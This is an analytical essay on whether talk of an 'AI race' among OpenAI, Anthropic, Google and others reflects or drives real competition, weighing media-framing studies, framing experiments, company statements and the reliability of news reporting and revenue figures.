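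Personal dislike probably makes cooperation harder, and it has a long history. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a New Yorker account of OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei worked there. Amodei had hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that AI companies form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to the same questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

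The rivalry is more than a clash between a careful man and an ambitious one, because anyone who succeeded Amodei and Altman would face the same investors and customers. Anyone running a small laboratory in competition with Google would have had to work out how to raise money, and Amodei has since had to do so on a much larger scale. Google rushed out Bard in 2023 even though its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had no famous quarrel with Altman.

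Parmy Olson's *Supremacy*, which won the Financial Times business book award in 2024, follows Altman and Hassabis as they try to keep control of their work and each end up depending on a technology giant. Michael Hiltzik, who reviewed it for the Los Angeles Times, complained that Olson didn't ask whether AI was worth fighting over. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) comes closer to addressing that question. She compares OpenAI to a colonial empire and writes about the people who supply the industry's labour, land and water, who barely appear in accounts that focus on two founders.

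### A prisoner's dilemma or a contest for money

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 30, 2026) reported growing agreement that AI might soon need to slow down, but also that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Unlike the feud story, this explains how people who sincerely fear AI can go on building it. It also gives every company an excuse not to slow down. OpenAI paused some training within weeks of the article, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, so both companies were able to slow down at least briefly.

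In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, published on September 22, Mills (2026) described the rivalry in financial terms. The headline put the amount at stake at $7 trillion and included the warning that safety "may always take a backseat to market domination". Financial motives fit some decisions well, such as OpenAI's early release of o1 while it was raising funds. But "always" was too strong, since Anthropic delayed its next model ten weeks later, shortly after going public. Financial motives also don't explain why some founders hurry because they think their own method is safer, and those founders might race just as hard with a patient investor.

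### Safety talk as marketing

In July 2026 Anthropic ran a commercial about asking "hard questions" of AI. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, thought it hinted at human extinction. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, explains in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that a company might want to do this because investors are paying for the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. He thinks a warning can be true and still help to sell the product, "intentional or not".

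Alexander replied six days later that the theory of a corporate plot is false. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology, and in 2017 he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race. People with no commercial interest in AI are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or more.

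This is strong evidence that the leaders believe their warnings, but it does not refute Serazio's claim that the warnings work as marketing, because a sincere warning can still attract investors. His own research is a better reason to doubt that claim. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found that they promoted efficiency and empowerment, so the companies' advertisers mostly seem to think that usefulness sells better than fear. Whether a warning is true depends on what the models can do, regardless of its effect on sales.

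### From "code red" to "pacing"

In December 2022, The New York Times reported that Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Google's Sundar Pichai said in March 2023 that he had not issued one himself, though others in the company might have used the phrase. Microsoft's Satya Nadella spoke more openly about competing with Google, telling The Verge in February 2023 that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

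Three years later the positions had reversed. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, several news organisations reported a memo in which Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He postponed advertising and some other products so staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. Both companies changed their priorities because of a rival, but only Google was reported to have planned to accept more risk.

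Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed the seriousness of the stakes. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* reported that Altman called the attack on Hugging Face "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". Amodei wrote in an essay that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) doubted that the essay would be a turning point.

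Not every leader adopted the new language. Mark Zuckerberg objected in July that the discussion was "so filled with doom", Semafor reported. Altman used both kinds of language, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described him as trying to "occupy both sides" of a divide between people who want to spread AI widely and people who want to build a way to slow it down.

Leaders seldom say in public that they are racing. Siegler writes that they "don't like to frame it that way publicly, but come on". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argued in 2025 that a race was the wrong metaphor because it implies a finish line and medals. His point about the technology is reasonable, but it doesn't show that companies ignore each other's release dates. OpenAI's denial that Google influenced the launch of GPT-4o is more useful because it concerns one decision that documents could confirm or contradict,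 though OpenAI has not published any.

"Pacing" is a racing term, and Siegler compares the summer of 2026 to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers follow a safety car and may not overtake. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since the companies had no formal agreement. It still helps explain why critics distrust pacing, because a rule against overtaking benefits whoever is in front.

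### Can calling it a race cause haste?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argued that race language is risky even before there is a real race. Someone who believes that rivals are racing has a reason to cut corners on safety and to see cooperation as a way of losing. When the rivals notice this, a real race can begin. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed describing AI in ways that encourage collaboration, but accepted that race language partly reflected real competition for researchers and between states. Their paper describes how race language could affect behavior, but does not measure its effects.

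Researchers have since measured how common the language is:

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Mainframes* | Over 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, 2012–2019 | More articles described a competition over time, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015 |
| *Contending Frames* | A search of over 7 million articles, 2012–2020 | Competition was the commonest of four frames, but over 95% of articles used none of them |
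| *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* | 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release | Coverage grew about tenfold and linked AI more closely with danger |

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, carried out the first two studies. *Mainframes* found that most articles mentioned competition to explain events, not to urge action. The Americans who most often used it to urge action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. They could gain from a race, which supports part of Transformer's account. In *Contending Frames*, the other frames were killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. The share of articles with no frame was high partly because some were plain financial reporting.

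Both studies ended before the chatbot boom, and they counted rivalry between countries together with rivalry between companies. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) covers the start of the boom but concentrates on danger and on who gets to speak. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) examines the lesson each news story implies and finds that North American coverage favoured caution over innovation or collaboration. A journalist can describe a race and warn against it in the same article, so readers of cautious coverage may still conclude that a race is under way.

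None of this shows that the words change anyone's decisions, but an older experiment suggests they can. In 2004, the psychologist Varda Liberman and colleagues reported that about two thirds of people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game", but only about a third did when a game with identical payoffs was called the "Wall Street Game". People who knew the players also predicted who would cooperate, and their predictions were nearly useless, which is another reason to be wary of explaining a rivalry by personality.

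A later experiment by the economist Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect when players chose at the same time, but not when one player could see the other's choice first. This suggests that the game's name changed what players expected of each other rather than what they wanted. Race language should therefore do most harm where companies can't see what their rivals are doing.

The effect on companies could be much smaller, because they have lawyers, months to decide and far more at stake than a student in a laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han cite the worry about race rhetoric, but their experiment compared different levels of risk, not different descriptions of the same game. Someone could test the effect of the description by running their game again and calling it a joint project for half of the players.

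### Does coverage change what companies do?

News coverage has changed some company practices. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company, and within a week OpenAI said it would not enforce the rule. Google published its missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about two weeks after Fortune's reporters asked for it, though Google had said the report was coming. In both cases reporters had exposed a single practice that was easy to fix. When the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing to days, which would have been harder to reverse, OpenAI defended the change.

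Coverage of who is winning has a less certain effect. In the winter of 2022, newspapers questioned whether Google had fallen behind, and Google moved faster. But its managers could see ChatGPT's popularity for themselves and would have worried without the headlines. In February 2023, when reporters noticed a factual mistake in Google's first advertisement for its chatbot, Bard, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. A company could conclude from such coverage either that it must move faster or that it must check its work.

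The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Jockeying for attention* compares AI reporting to horse-race coverage of elections, which tends to exaggerate the leader's strengths and the trailing candidate's weaknesses. If investors and recruits read such coverage, a small gap between two models could lead to a larger gap in money and staff, giving the trailing company more reason to rush. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it. A researcher could compare how companies respond to close results that made headlines and to equally close results that didn't.

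The best evidence that talk of an AI race matters is about governments. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also quotes Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, who was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 plan for "global dominance" in AI. Sacks said a Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes the effect that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted.

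### How far can readers trust the reporting?

Employees can lose their jobs or shares by talking to reporters, so much of the best reporting relies on anonymous sources. Parekh relays an Axios report from November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their best internal models are too dangerous to release. That many sources are enough to rule out a single grudge, but they are well under 1% of the two companies' staff, so their number doesn't show how common the view is. A rumour that a company has a model too powerful to sell can also help its technical standing.

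Readers sometimes cannot tell whether a source is independent. In August 2026, Axios wrote, "We're told Altman has talked with the White House". The information could have come from the White House, a critic or Altman's own staff, and readers would want to weigh it differently in each case.

Reports also become more dramatic as others repeat them. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI executives were privately preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophe, probably a cyberattack. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can’t Fire*, drew on the Axios report and another outlet's summary of it, and told readers that the event was "Not a hypothetical" but expected. Further down, he included OpenAI's reply that it plans for a range of scenarios and treats none as inevitable.

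A leaked document, such as Amodei's memo about OpenAI, is usually good evidence of its writer's views but poor evidence about the people it criticises. The emails from Musk's lawsuit are authentic, and people wrote them without expecting the public to read them, but each side chose the ones that helped its case.

Many news organisations also do business with AI companies or are suing them. The Financial Times has licensed its articles to OpenAI since April 2024, and OpenAI has paid for new Axios local newsletters since early 2025. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in December 2023. The Washington Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, the founder and executive chair of Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors.

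There is little sign that these ties shaped the most important stories. The Financial Times published its damaging report on OpenAI's testing a year after signing the licence. The New York Times was already suing Microsoft when it reported that the company had tested Bing without a safety board's approval, but Microsoft confirmed the report. The Washington Post's account of the week spent testing GPT-4o included confirmation from a member of the testing team. Commercial ties may have more influence on which stories editors never pursue, and outsiders can't see those.

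Striking revenue figures need careful reading because they depend on how sales are annualised. In March 2026 Goldman, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion. OpenAI had multiplied four weeks of sales by 12. Multiplying by 13, the number of four-week periods in a year, would give about $27 billion. One unnamed source preferred to extrapolate from the latest week, which gave nearly $30 billion. Anthropic's figure was $19 billion, so OpenAI's lead was between $6 billion and nearly $11 billion.

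In May a Fortune headline said that Anthropic "grew 80-fold in a single quarter". This cannot be literally true, because Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year was about 14 times that of a year earlier. The number may be one quarter's growth projected over a full year, since revenue that triples four quarters in a row ends up 81 times as large.

Headlines can exaggerate restraint as well as speed. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest companies had "set aside years of feuds and competition" to endorse a slower pace. However, the companies had not agreed to any limit.
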